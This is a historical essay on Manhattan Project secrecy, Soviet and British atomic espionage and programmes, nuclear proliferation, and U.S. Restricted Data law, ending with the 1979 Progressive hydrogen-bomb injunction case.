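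Feynman then learned that the colonel in charge wanted him to give the staff safety rules without explaining how neutrons worked. He replied that people could not follow the rules reliably unless they understood the reasons. Oppenheimer had told him to say, if the right people did not attend the meeting, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety. Feynman used the same warning to demand a full explanation for the staff. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Feynman explained why slow neutrons were more effective, why the boxes had to stand apart, and how cadmium in the solutions would absorb neutrons. The engineers formed groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plant.

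Other records support the outline of Feynman's account. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* confirms that he worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge. Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster*, a local retelling that draws on James Gleick's biography of Feynman, says that the plant kept uranium solution in drums of 300 to 3,000 gallons, arranged in potentially unsafe ways in several buildings. It credits Feynman with discovering this, whereas Feynman credited Segrè. The project also appears to have taken the hazard seriously. Callihan (1985), in *An Additional Comment on the "Weinberg" Issue*, recalls that in 1945 a group at Oak Ridge worked with Louis Slotin of Los Alamos to test when highly enriched uranium would go critical, and that he and two colleagues described the first of a series of such studies in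 a "special hazards" report.

Feynman recalled these conversations some thirty years later, and he was a practised storyteller. Wellerstein observes that in Feynman's stories secrecy is usually an absurd bureaucracy run by lesser minds. In this one, the colonel listens and quickly makes a sensible decision, which is a reason to think Feynman did not simply bend the story to his usual pattern. His remark that the plant would have blown up is too strong if it suggests a blast like a bomb's. A solution that goes critical heats up and pushes itself apart, but its radiation can kill people nearby. In 1958 enriched uranium solution went critical in a drum at Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant and irradiated several workers. Y-12's *Remembering the 1958 Nuclear Criticality Accident* gives the main lesson as keeping large containers away from such solutions.

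The trouble at Oak Ridge came from following the secrecy rules as written. Feynman said that what he taught there was elementary at Los Alamos, so the project already had the knowledge that would have kept the workers safe. But under the need-to-know rule, officers had to decide what each job required, and they did not know enough physics to see that workers storing uranium needed to understand some of it.

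### What the British could know

Britain had begun by sharing generously. In September 1940, while the United States was still neutral, Sir Henry Tizard, a scientific adviser to the British government, led a mission to Washington. His team brought the cavity magnetron, which made powerful, compact radar possible, and information on the jet engine and other military inventions. Britain needed American factories, so the mission did not insist on an equally valuable secret in return for each one it gave. John Cockcroft, a physicist on the mission, also discussed fission research with the Americans, who then had less to offer.

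By late 1942 the Americans were well ahead, and the army was tightening its rules. Visiting British scientists thought that compartments had already made efficient work impossible, and they soon found that the Americans were using the policy as an excuse to withhold information. In January 1943 James Conant, a chemist and one of the project's civilian leaders, set out a stricter principle, under which the United States would share only what Britain could use in the current war. Since Britain could not build the enormous plants in time, it would learn almost nothing about them. The British thought this was a poor return for what they had given. The Americans suspected them of wanting the information for a nuclear industry after the war, especially because the head of the British project came from the chemical company ICI. Wellerstein thinks that Groves's wish to keep the knowledge from all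 other nations surely included Britain.

Roosevelt and Winston Churchill settled the dispute at Quebec on 19 August 1943. They agreed that their countries would not use the bomb against each other, and that neither would use it against anyone else or pass information to third parties without the other's consent. Churchill let the American president decide what commercial benefit Britain should have after the war. Scientists from the two countries working on the same part of the problem could exchange information fully. Sharing information about the design and operation of the big plants required separate arrangements, which a joint committee in Washington would oversee.

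British scientists' access therefore depended on their jobs. James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, led the British mission and saw more of the project than almost any other foreigner. About twenty of the mission's scientists worked at Los Alamos, where they joined the open discussions, and another group worked on electromagnetic separation at Berkeley. None worked at Hanford. The division by topic somewhat limited what a disloyal member could reveal. Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union from within the mission, knew a great deal about bomb design but, according to Shapin, seems to have known little about how to produce plutonium.

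### Keeping it out of the newspapers

American newspapers and radio stations had no legal duty to keep the project secret. The Office of Censorship issued a wartime code of subjects to avoid, and editors followed it voluntarily. When Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's wartime research office, proposed in February 1943 to add atomic energy to the code, Groves feared that it might do more harm than good, since a list of forbidden words would draw the attention of every editor in the country to the subject. The censors persuaded him that there was no better way.

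On 28 June 1943 Byron Price, director of the Office of Censorship, sent a confidential note to 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and all American radio stations, according to the New York Review of Science Fiction's *Beyond "Deadline"* (2017). He asked them not to mention atom smashing, atomic energy or fission, the military use of cyclotrons or heavy water, or a list of elements that included uranium and thorium. Project staff meanwhile checked some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for slips.

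Complete press silence would have been suspicious near the big sites. At Hanford the army had displaced many residents to get the land, and some of the land cases were in court. The censors advised Groves to let local papers cover such matters as long as they did not reveal the site's purpose or connect Hanford with the other sites. They understood that silence could be a clue, as the missing articles in physics journals had been. Los Alamos was remote enough for the army to try to keep it out of the press altogether.

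Even so, some major newspaper broke the rules on atomic subjects every couple of weeks, Wellerstein told the radio station WQXR. In late 1943 a Washington Post columnist mentioned a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State, and Tennessee papers quoted an official about secret work at Oak Ridge on a weapon that might end the war. The president of the University of California, which managed Los Alamos, did not know what the laboratory was really doing and said in a speech that the university had a secret laboratory working on a death ray.

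Wellerstein considers an article in the Cleveland Press of 13 March 1944 the worst leak. John Raper, a columnist, wrote about a "forbidden city" after a holiday in New Mexico. He named Los Alamos and Oppenheimer, estimated the population at 5,000 to 6,000, and reported rumours of huge explosions and of mechanics who never finished a piece of work before passing it on. He also reported a beam that could stop aircraft engines. A spy could have inferred a good deal from a secret town full of scientists under a well-known theoretical physicist, even though the article did not reveal the bomb. The censors stopped Time magazine from following up the story. Groves looked into having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, but dropped the idea when he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

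German and Japanese intelligence seem to have done little with the article, if they noticed it. Wellerstein attributes this partly to luck and partly to the weakness of Axis intelligence in America, since the true reports were mixed in with many fanciful ones. Others did work out that a bomb project existed, including Georgy Flerov in the Soviet Union and, according to Wellerstein, a group of Indian physicists who did so just by paying attention.

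Price nevertheless called the bomb the "best-kept single secret of the war" in a New York Times article of 9 August 1945. Wellerstein doubts this, saying that the army promoted the story although Washington politicians and journalists had known before Hiroshima that the army was working on a new weapon involving atomic energy. The claim looked weaker still once the extent of Soviet spying came out. The leaks to the press, however, revealed where the work was being done and that it was important, but almost nothing about how to separate uranium or build an implosion bomb.

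### The Smyth Report

In early 1944, project officials had started planning for the end of this secrecy. Once the army used the bomb, reporters would ask questions and thousands of scientists would want to talk. Officials thought that releasing some information would make it easier to protect the rest, according to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*. They prepared press releases, and Groves commissioned an official history from Smyth.

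The government published the history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, days after the bombing of Hiroshima. It described the project's organization, the physics of chain reactions, the basic methods for producing uranium-235 and plutonium, and a few facts about how the bomb fitted together, but it left out implosion. Princeton University Press reprinted it, allowed anyone to copy it, and had sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946. Physicists who had worked on the bomb learned from it what their colleagues in other compartments had been doing.

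Many important people opposed publishing the report. The official defence was that scientists in the field already knew each item in it or would soon discover it, or that another country could build a bomb without it. The last two claims depended on guesses about other countries' abilities. Soviet scientists read the report avidly, and it was published in Russian, so it was of some use to them. It could show them which methods had worked, though not how to build the equipment.

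The report also limited what cleared scientists could discuss to its own contents. Its choice of material shaped how the public understood the bomb, too. Wellerstein argues, in a passage that Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues quote, that attention to high-level administration and basic physics "preserved technical secrecy". Readers learned a lot about the physicists and much less about the chemists, metallurgists and engineers, whose methods the army most wanted to protect.

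Wilson (2021) writes in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* that the scientists who had helped run wartime secrecy regarded its harshest limits as temporary. Oppenheimer, for one, wanted to control nuclear materials more than documents. Congress instead chose to control information, and in 1946 it gave nuclear secrecy a permanent legal basis.

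## What rivals learned, and how much time it saved them

The United States carried out the first atomic bomb test, Trinity, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted four years and six weeks. Soviet records and the memories of Soviet bomb scientists are better evidence than American files, which alone cannot show how far secrecy lengthened that period or how far Soviet spies shortened it. Both Soviet sources became accessible from the late 1980s, and the historian David Holloway drew on them for *Stalin and the Bomb*, the first attempt at a full history of the Soviet project.

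### What each spy could reach

For a couple of years Moscow learned about the bomb mainly through Britain. The historian John Earl Haynes told the Nuclear Museum that Soviet intelligence had named American scientists it wanted to recruit but never managed to contact any of them. In autumn 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed on the findings of the MAUD report, in which British physicists concluded that a bomb was feasible.

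From 1944 the Soviet Union had sources inside Los Alamos. Ord (2022) describes what the main spies could see. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born theorist who had worked on the British project since May 1941, was at Los Alamos from August 1944 to August 1946 and supplied very detailed documents on the implosion bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, described implosion and the purification of plutonium. David Greenglass, a machinist, worked on the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that focus the blast inward. He passed on details of the lenses and of the initiator at the bomb's centre. George Koval, a radiation officer at Oak Ridge, also sent information about initiators.

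Compartmentalization limited Greenglass most clearly. He could describe parts he had helped make, but as a machinist he had no need to know the calculations behind them. Koval worked at a uranium site, far from the designers, but still learned something about a bomb component. Compartmentalization limited Fuchs less because his job was to understand how the parts worked together, and Oppenheimer's policy of open discussion let him hear about most of the rest of the work, except plutonium production.

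The list of spies may still be incomplete. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019) reports that Haynes and Harvey Klehr had identified another spy, Oscar Seborer. An associate told an informant that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb", but the historians were still waiting for files that would show what his work had been.

### How Kurchatov used the material

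Soviet leaders did nothing with the MAUD report for about a year. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected the report was a British trick. In September 1942, after more intelligence and appeals such as Georgy Flerov's, Stalin ordered a small research project. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist chosen to run it, read the report that autumn and judged the bomb much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought.

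In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway explains that the Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had already calculated in 1941 that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile uranium. They built on a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, had published openly. Peierls had wondered whether to publish it, and he used the same work in the secret memorandum that led to the MAUD report.

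Spies helped more with reactors. Soviet physicists had considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator, which they had calculated would need enriched uranium. In March 1943 they learned that the Americans and British were working on reactors that used natural uranium. This prompted them to try other layouts, and they almost immediately found the right one, with lumps of uranium spaced through the moderator. That month they also learned that reactors would make plutonium, and that plutonium could fuel a bomb. They found the 1940 *Physical Review* letter on neptunium only after learning this. It had been available for almost three years, but nobody in Moscow had seen why it mattered.

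Ord also reports that Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite as a moderator in the *Physical Review* in 1940, the year Enrico Fermi withheld his own. The Germans appear to have missed it. Fermi's silence may therefore have protected less than people usually think, because a careful German reader could have found similar information in the same journal.

Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues about the intelligence. He proposed promising lines of research and dropped ideas into seminars, and the physicists then did the work themselves, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of Holloway's book. Many assumed another Soviet group was working on the same problems. Kurchatov gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. Khariton, the chief bomb designer, saw some of the intelligence material, which eventually totaled about 10,000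 typewritten pages.

This arrangement made people repeat work that the Americans had already done, but it also let Kurchatov trust an American figure when scientists who had not seen it arrived at the same one. Peierls, reviewing Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, notes that Khariton's team had to check everything in Fuchs's description of the bomb because they could not be sure it was reliable. Beria never fully trusted the scientists, and after the 1949 test he asked a physicist who had watched an American explosion in 1946 whether this one had looked the same.

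The Soviet managers followed the American plutonium design because they were under pressure to finish quickly and had good information about it. Public sources also helped. The first release of the Smyth Report contained a sentence on reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can stop a reactor. The Americans cut the sentence from the next release, and Soviet readers who compared the two versions line by line noticed the omission.

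### What the Americans expected

Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb, and Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) traces the forecasts made by CIA analysts.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | When the Soviet bomb would come |
|---|---|---|
| Leslie Groves | September 1945 | In about 10 years |
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | In perhaps 6 years |
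| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | In 15 to 20 years, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | In about 5 years |
| CIA analysts | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| Arthur Compton | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly not before 1970 |
| CIA analysts | July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

All of these dates were too late. The CIA's analysts repeated their 1953 estimate in a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. According to the National Security Archive, they gave the 1953 date again in September, after the test and three days before President Truman announced it.

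The analysts had based their estimate mostly on uranium supply. Groves had quietly secured 97 percent of the world's known uranium for the United States and its partners, and the known Soviet ore was poor. In 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of that purity had no plausible use except in making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of the metal a month. The analysts acknowledged that this pointed to two large reactors, but they trusted prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviets lacked the ore to run them.

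Steury adds that the analysts based their timetable on the American project. That left out what the Soviets had gained from spies, publications and German scientists, and from knowing that a bomb would work.

American secrecy made forecasts of the first Soviet bomb worse. Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to expect the Soviets to take longer. Groves knew about his uranium monopoly, unlike most other forecasters, and he thought little of Soviet engineers. Many of the physicists had met their Soviet counterparts before the war and respected them. But Gordin doesn't credit the physicists with better reasoning, because the obstacles Groves named were what slowed the Soviets most. Groves had not allowed for a dictator who could force a ruined economy to build a nuclear industry.

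Americans expected the first Soviet bomb in 1953, and it came in 1949. Much of that gap came from an American error about ore, so the whole gap should not be counted as time saved by spies.

### Estimates of the time saved

Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one, which implies that intelligence saved it two or three years. He reasoned that the country had strong physicists who had made much progress in working out the conditions for an explosive chain reaction before the German invasion. Ord says the usual estimate is one to two years. He cites the historian Richard Rhodes, who estimates two years, mainly because the Soviets learned about the plutonium route in March 1943 rather than in August 1945, when the Smyth Report would have told them.

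Rhodes's argument depends on how much the Soviets could do with the knowledge in the meantime. Kurchatov began designing a reactor in 1943, but he had very little uranium. Holloway estimates that the whole project employed at most about a thousand people in early 1945. That May, its leaders asked for only 400 more for Kurchatov's laboratory. Stalin made the bomb his first priority only after Hiroshima, which proved that such a weapon worked. No security system could have kept that secret once the United States had used the bomb.

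After August 1945, the speed of the Soviet project depended largely on materials. Soviet leaders did not know where they would get their uranium. Khariton and a colleague found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor, which started in December 1946. Larger deposits were found in the Soviet zone of Germany that year. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or looking for uranium. Kurchatov's original target for the bomb had been 1947, but the reactor that made its plutonium did not start until June 1948 and had long stoppages.

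The stolen bomb design probably saved the Soviets time even if plutonium was the bottleneck, because it let them work on the design before they had the plutonium. Los Alamos had needed samples of reactor-made plutonium to discover that a gun-type bomb would fail, and then about a year to develop implosion. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to test, and Holloway says the warning from Fuchs was completely new to them. Without that warning, they might have discovered the problem only after their production reactor started in 1948, and a year's delay from that point would have pushed the test into 1950 or later. This suggests that the stolen design saved a year or more, but it doesn't establish Holloway's upper figure of three years.

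The hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusion, offers a partial comparison with the atomic bomb. In 1948 Fuchs sent Moscow an account of two-year-old American ideas that turned out to be a dead end. Soviet managers gave it to Zeldovich's group but not to Igor Tamm's, where the young Andrei Sakharov proposed a different design without having seen it. The Soviets tested his design in August 1953. In November 1955, three years after the United States, they tested a bomb based on the more powerful American principle, which Holloway believes they worked out themselves. With little useful help from spies, they were about three years behind on the hydrogen bomb, compared with four on the atomic bomb. By then they had uranium, reactors and trained staff, which is further reason to think that industry mattered at least as much as secrets.

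### Britain and the knowledge its scientists took home

Britain began the first concerted bomb programme, then moved its experts into the American one as a junior partner (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). In 1946 Congress cut off Britain's access to American nuclear data, but the British scientists still remembered what they had learned.

William Penney, a mathematician who had been at Los Alamos, learned in May 1947 that he would lead the British bomb project. He began assembling a team in June. By 1 July he had completed a report that described the American implosion bomb, listed the tasks needed to reproduce it and identified the open questions, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. Soviet intelligence had needed years and several spies to collect a comparable description.

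Even so, Britain did not test a bomb until October 1952, more than five years after Penney's report. Mackenzie and Spinardi note in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Britain and the Soviet Union both took longer to copy the bomb than the Manhattan Project had taken to invent it. They think tacit knowledge explains part of this. A drawing could not give Soviet engineers the skills to make the parts. The British ran into many practical problems, and their final design differed significantly from the American one. The physicists at Los Alamos had also underestimated this work. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to go there because designing the bomb would be too easy, yet the laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff.

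Production delays could explain much of the same record. Like the Soviets, the British had to build reactors and chemical plants before they had plutonium, and none of the British mission had worked at Hanford. Britain also had no equivalent of Stalin's labour camps. The veterans' memories clearly saved Penney's team much searching, but nobody knows when Britain would have tested a bomb without them. Those memories were most useful for the bomb's design, which was also the part Fuchs had given to Moscow.

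### Why so few countries have the bomb

After Britain, France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. Today only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Secrecy is a poor explanation for this small number, because the basic knowledge had spread much further. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear security, notes in Asterisk that about a dozen countries seriously considered or pursued the bomb from the 1950s on, including Sweden, Canada and Australia. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have a nuclear military capability by the 1970s. If lack of knowledge had been the main barrier, nearly all the industrial countries with the best physicists would have built a bomb.

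Fissile material is a much bigger barrier. A country needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that produce them are expensive and difficult to hide. The American government weakened this barrier in the 1950s by sharing civilian nuclear technology through its Atoms for Peace programme. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and accepted international safeguards on their civilian facilities. India's nuclear test in 1974 led exporters to tighten their rules, starting with a list of items they would sell only under safeguards.

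Political pressure and promises of protection gave governments reasons not to build a bomb. The United States offered security guarantees to allies that agreed not to build one, while the Soviet Union restrained its allies. The United Nations imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. Robichaud thinks a shared norm against acquiring the bomb may have mattered more than any of these. After 1974 only three more countries, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea, built a bomb, and South Africa later dismantled its six warheads.

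These influences are hard to separate because a government that gives up a weapons programme may have several reasons and admit to only one. Secrecy probably still helped by keeping detailed designs and manufacturing methods scarce, which made the work harder for countries that did try. Mackenzie and Spinardi note that Iraq bought much of the equipment it wanted but by 1991 had not solved the problems of making fissile material or designing a weapon. Controls on materials also depend partly on secrecy, because a country that obtains the plans for an enrichment plant can try to make its own bomb fuel.

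## The law of atomic secrets and the Progressive case

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the army's nuclear work to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). It also created Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear secrets.

The category could have been narrower. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, in December 1945, would have restricted technical information but left "basic scientific information" free. A witness told the Senate committee that the two "run into one another in indescribable confusion", and the final Act covered both. According to Arvin Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, Congress thought the Espionage Act too weak to protect atomic secrets, and news of Soviet spying in early 1946 strengthened this view. Wilson says that Restricted Data might never have existed if General Groves had not leaked the news of a spy ring in Canada while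 the committee was at work. The timing fits Wilson's claim, but Roebke (2021), in *To the Grave*, another review of Wellerstein's history, calls the account of how Groves outmanoeuvred the scientists credible speculation that goes beyond what the archive shows.

### What the statute covers

Since 1954, Restricted Data has meant "all data" on three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes anything the government has declassified. The definition covers private work because it does not depend on who owns the data or where they came from.

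This hardly mattered in 1946, because the government owned nearly all the fissionable material in the country and ran the laboratories that used it, so almost all new nuclear information came from inside a secret programme. Congress replaced the Act in 1954 because companies wanted to build power reactors and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology with friendly countries. After that, a company could more easily produce Restricted Data with its own staff and money.

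The table compares the 1946 Act with current law, as set out in the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* and *Control of Information*.

| | 1946 Act | Law now |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon data covered | Manufacture and use | Design, manufacture and use |
| Penalty for disclosure with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Up to 20 years in prison and $20,000; death or life in prison if the jury recommended it and the offender meant to injure the United States | Up to life in prison; fine of up to $100,000 |
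| Penalty for disclosure with reason to believe that someone will use the data in those ways | Up to 10 years and $10,000 | Up to 10 years and $50,000 |
| Test for declassifying | Publication would not adversely affect the common defence and security | Publication would pose no undue risk to the common defence and security |

Congress removed the death penalty from these provisions in 1969. The "reason to believe" offence matters most for journalists because prosecutors do not have to prove that the writer wanted to help anyone. They have to prove only that the writer had reason to expect that the data would harm the United States or give an advantage to "any foreign nation", which could be an ally.

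Prosecuting someone for a disclosure cannot undo it, so the law also lets the government act in advance. Under the U.S. Code's section on injunctions, the Attorney General may ask a court to stop anyone the Atomic Energy Commission believes is about to violate the Atomic Energy Act. The Department of Energy has held the commission's powers over information since 1977.

The department must keep Restricted Data under continuous review and release whatever passes the "undue risk" test, which Congress meant to be easier to meet than the 1946 Act's test. If the data mainly concern the military use of weapons, the Department of Defense must agree, and the President settles any dispute. The two departments can also move such data into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite the name, but which military personnel can see with an ordinary military clearance.

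For decades officials considered declassification final. By the early 1980s they regretted some of what they had released, partly because of India's nuclear test in 1974. In 1981 Congress let the Department of Energy restrict certain declassified information, including some on weapons, without making it secret again. The department's regulations exempt documents already widely available, for example in a public library.

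### What "born secret" means

Information that fits the statutory definition of Restricted Data has that status from the moment someone produces it, without any official decision. Ordinary classification under the President's executive order requires such a decision. Officials and lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" or "born classified" for this reason, though the phrase "born secret" does not appear in the statute. Officials still have to judge whether a particular document fits the definition, and they can declassify it if it does.

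The Act does not make it a crime to think of a bomb design or write one down. Quist explains that anyone may produce Restricted Data but may not pass it to unauthorized people, and that someone without a clearance could, in theory, lose the right to possess their own work. *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), from the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter Secrecy News, gives a hypothetical example in which a citizen sketches a weapon on a napkin and the government claims a right to seize the napkin.

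The doctrine covers only part of nuclear science. Much of nuclear physics lies outside the three subjects in the definition, and officials have declassified much of what lies inside them. Wallerstein's 1982 statement that the law automatically classified "all information about atomic energy" is therefore too broad. The same statute directs the government to permit and encourage the spread of scientific and technical information about atomic energy.

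Officials have not always treated new work as secret from the start, even when it fell within the definition. Under rules dating from 1967 and 1972, researchers could work openly on new methods of separating isotopes until a method showed a reasonable potential for producing practical quantities of special nuclear material. This exception did not cover gaseous diffusion and centrifuges, which were already known to work.

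Since 1998, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy has been able to classify privately generated information as Restricted Data. The decision must be in writing, and the department must announce it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, though the Code of Federal Regulations' *Can information generated by private entities* allows the notice to omit all details. The department adopted the rule after public interest groups criticized the idea that it could classify private work at all. The rule is hard to reconcile with a doctrine under which the information was already secret, but it at least gives private researchers a decision they can identify and dispute.

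### Three cases that never reached a court

In March 1950 *Scientific American* was printing an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos. The AEC asked the magazine to remove certain passages. It cut several sentences and destroyed their printing plates, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed. No judge considered whether the AEC could have compelled this.

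In the mid or late 1960s, the AEC asked four companies to stop their private research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed, and they did. The AEC had given the companies permits to see secret information for this work, so they already depended on its goodwill. By stopping, they gave up work that might have become a business, which is a much greater sacrifice than giving up a few sentences of an article.

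The third case concerned SILEX, a process that enriches uranium with lasers. Silex Systems, an Australian company, had been developing it since 1992, and USEC, an American enrichment company, had bought rights to it in 1996. A cheaper way to make reactor fuel could also make bomb fuel more cheaply. In June 2001 the Secretary of Energy classified parts of the process. The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) was the first public notice under the 1998 rule. It is a few sentences long and does not identify the classified parts. An official described the procedure as "non-adversarial", and the owners did not contest it.

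The specialist newsletter Secrecy News later called SILEX the only case in which the government had classified private information under the Act, but then had to publish a correction. The department's director of classification recalled at least one other case, involving a different laser enrichment method. His predecessor remembered that some laser fusion work by a private company, KMS Fusion, had also been considered classified in the early 1970s. Because these accounts came from memory and the newsletter had not found the cases in public sources, nobody outside the government can say how many there have been.

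### How Morland found his secret

Howard Morland, a freelance writer and activist with little training in physics and no security clearance, set out in the late 1970s to learn how a hydrogen bomb works. According to Wilson, he interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who had worked out the key idea in 1951 with the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Morland was writing for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. Its editor, Erwin Knoll, thought that publishing the article would show that official secrecy was oppressive and ineffective.

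According to the judge's opinion, Warren (1979), *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, the managing editor, Samuel Day, had the article delivered to the Department of Energy on 27 February 1979 and asked officials to check its technical accuracy. They concluded that a significant part of it was Restricted Data. On 2 March an assistant secretary offered to help the magazine rewrite that part so that the article could appear. Five days later the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish unless the government promptly obtained a restraining order.

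The government sued on 8 March. The next day Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee, took over the case from a colleague who had disqualified himself, and barred publication until he could hold a full hearing.

The government was asking for a prior restraint, a legal ban on speech before publication, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court had recognized a narrow exception for information such as the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971, it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions on Vietnam. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in that case that he could not say disclosure would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country, and his wording became the usual standard.

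### The argument over public facts

The government conceded that some of the information in Morland's article was public, but argued that scattered public facts could cause irreparable harm once someone selected the right ones, combined them and explained how they fitted together. An earlier release of a fact, or even its formal declassification, did not settle the matter, because a court had to compare the practical effects of the old and new disclosures. Bethe, whose own article the AEC had censored in 1950, swore in an affidavit for the government that the public literature did not contain the design concepts in the manuscript. Theodore Postol, one of the defence's experts, had used an article by Bethe as a source for his affidavit.

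The government's claim about compilation has some merit. A foreign weapons team that reads everything published on hydrogen bombs will find wrong ideas as well as right ones and may spend years testing the wrong ones. An article that picks out the right ones saves that time even if everything in it has already been published. But the claim has no obvious limit. Scholars and reporters also select and combine public facts, and the government could use the same theory to restrain them when they do it well.

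The defence replied that any diligent person could find what Morland had found, and that other countries already had the information or could get it. If a writer with no clearance could work out the design from interviews and encyclopedias, the state could not claim to own it. According to Roebke, Morland later discovered that the government had already declassified the secret by mistake. Roebke names the AEC as the plaintiff, although Congress had abolished it by then, so his account of the lawsuit is not reliable in every detail.

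The defence also objected on practical grounds that the lawsuit itself confirmed the secret. Before the government sued, a foreign reader of Morland's article could not have known whether an amateur had got the design right. Afterwards there were sworn statements that much of the article described the essential design of American weapons, and Warren wrote in his public opinion that no correct description had appeared before. Even with the article suppressed, anyone who followed the case knew that interviews and library research could lead to the right answer. If the government had declined to comment instead of suing, however, the magazine would have published the article.

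### Why Warren granted the injunction

Warren concluded that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find in the public record. He also gave weight to Morland's skill in asking the right questions and recognizing which facts mattered, comparing him to the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. The defence could have used the same example to argue that keeping the figure secret achieved little once the photograph was published.

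The judge thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid blind alleys and get a hydrogen bomb sooner. He did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, because a country would still need large, sophisticated industry and talented scientists. Only five countries had a hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test, and he took this as a sign that the information was harder to obtain than the defence said. Lack of industry, money or desire for such a weapon would also explain why so few countries had one.

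The judge then distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers case. The Pentagon Papers were historical, and the government had given no convincing reason why releasing them would cause more than embarrassment. Most important to him, the Atomic Energy Act specifically prohibited disclosing this kind of information, and he held that disclosure included publishing it in a magazine. He also saw no reason why citizens needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. Morland disagreed, and the judge was in effect deciding for readers what they needed to know.

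Warren rested his decision on what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly blocked the article, he would seriously infringe the magazine's rights, but a later court could correct him. Wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He compared the article to a report of troop movements in wartime and concluded that it fell within the exception in *Near*.

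His argument depends much more on the severity of the harm than on its likelihood. He wrote in his discussion that the article "could possibly" help a country move faster, but in his formal findings he wrote that publication "will result in" direct, immediate and irreparable damage. The evidence he described supports the first statement better than the second. A country that read the article would still have needed years to build the industry he thought essential, and in that time other governments could have tried to stop it. If a small chance of catastrophe meets the standard, judges could restrain almost any publication about a sufficiently dangerous technology. But a standard that requires near certainty might never let a court stop the spread of a weapon design, because the damage would come years later and through other people's decisions.

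Warren was reluctant to issue the injunction. The Federation of American Scientists had urged a settlement out of court, warning that similar disputes might arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. Warren offered the parties a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge, all with security clearances. The panel would try to agree on cuts within ten days. He noted that many in the press feared a damaging precedent if the case went to higher courts. The offer failed, and Warren issued what he believed was the first American injunction of its kind against a publication.

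### The Hansen letter

The magazine appealed. While the case was pending, Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who collected information on nuclear weapons, wrote a long letter about the case to Senator Charles Percy. The letter included his own account of how a hydrogen bomb works, and he sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection*, a small daily in the magazine's home city, printed it on 16 September 1979. The government dropped the lawsuit the next day because it could no longer prevent the disclosure it had sued to stop.

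The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October without ruling on the merits. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November, according to Parker's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* (2009).

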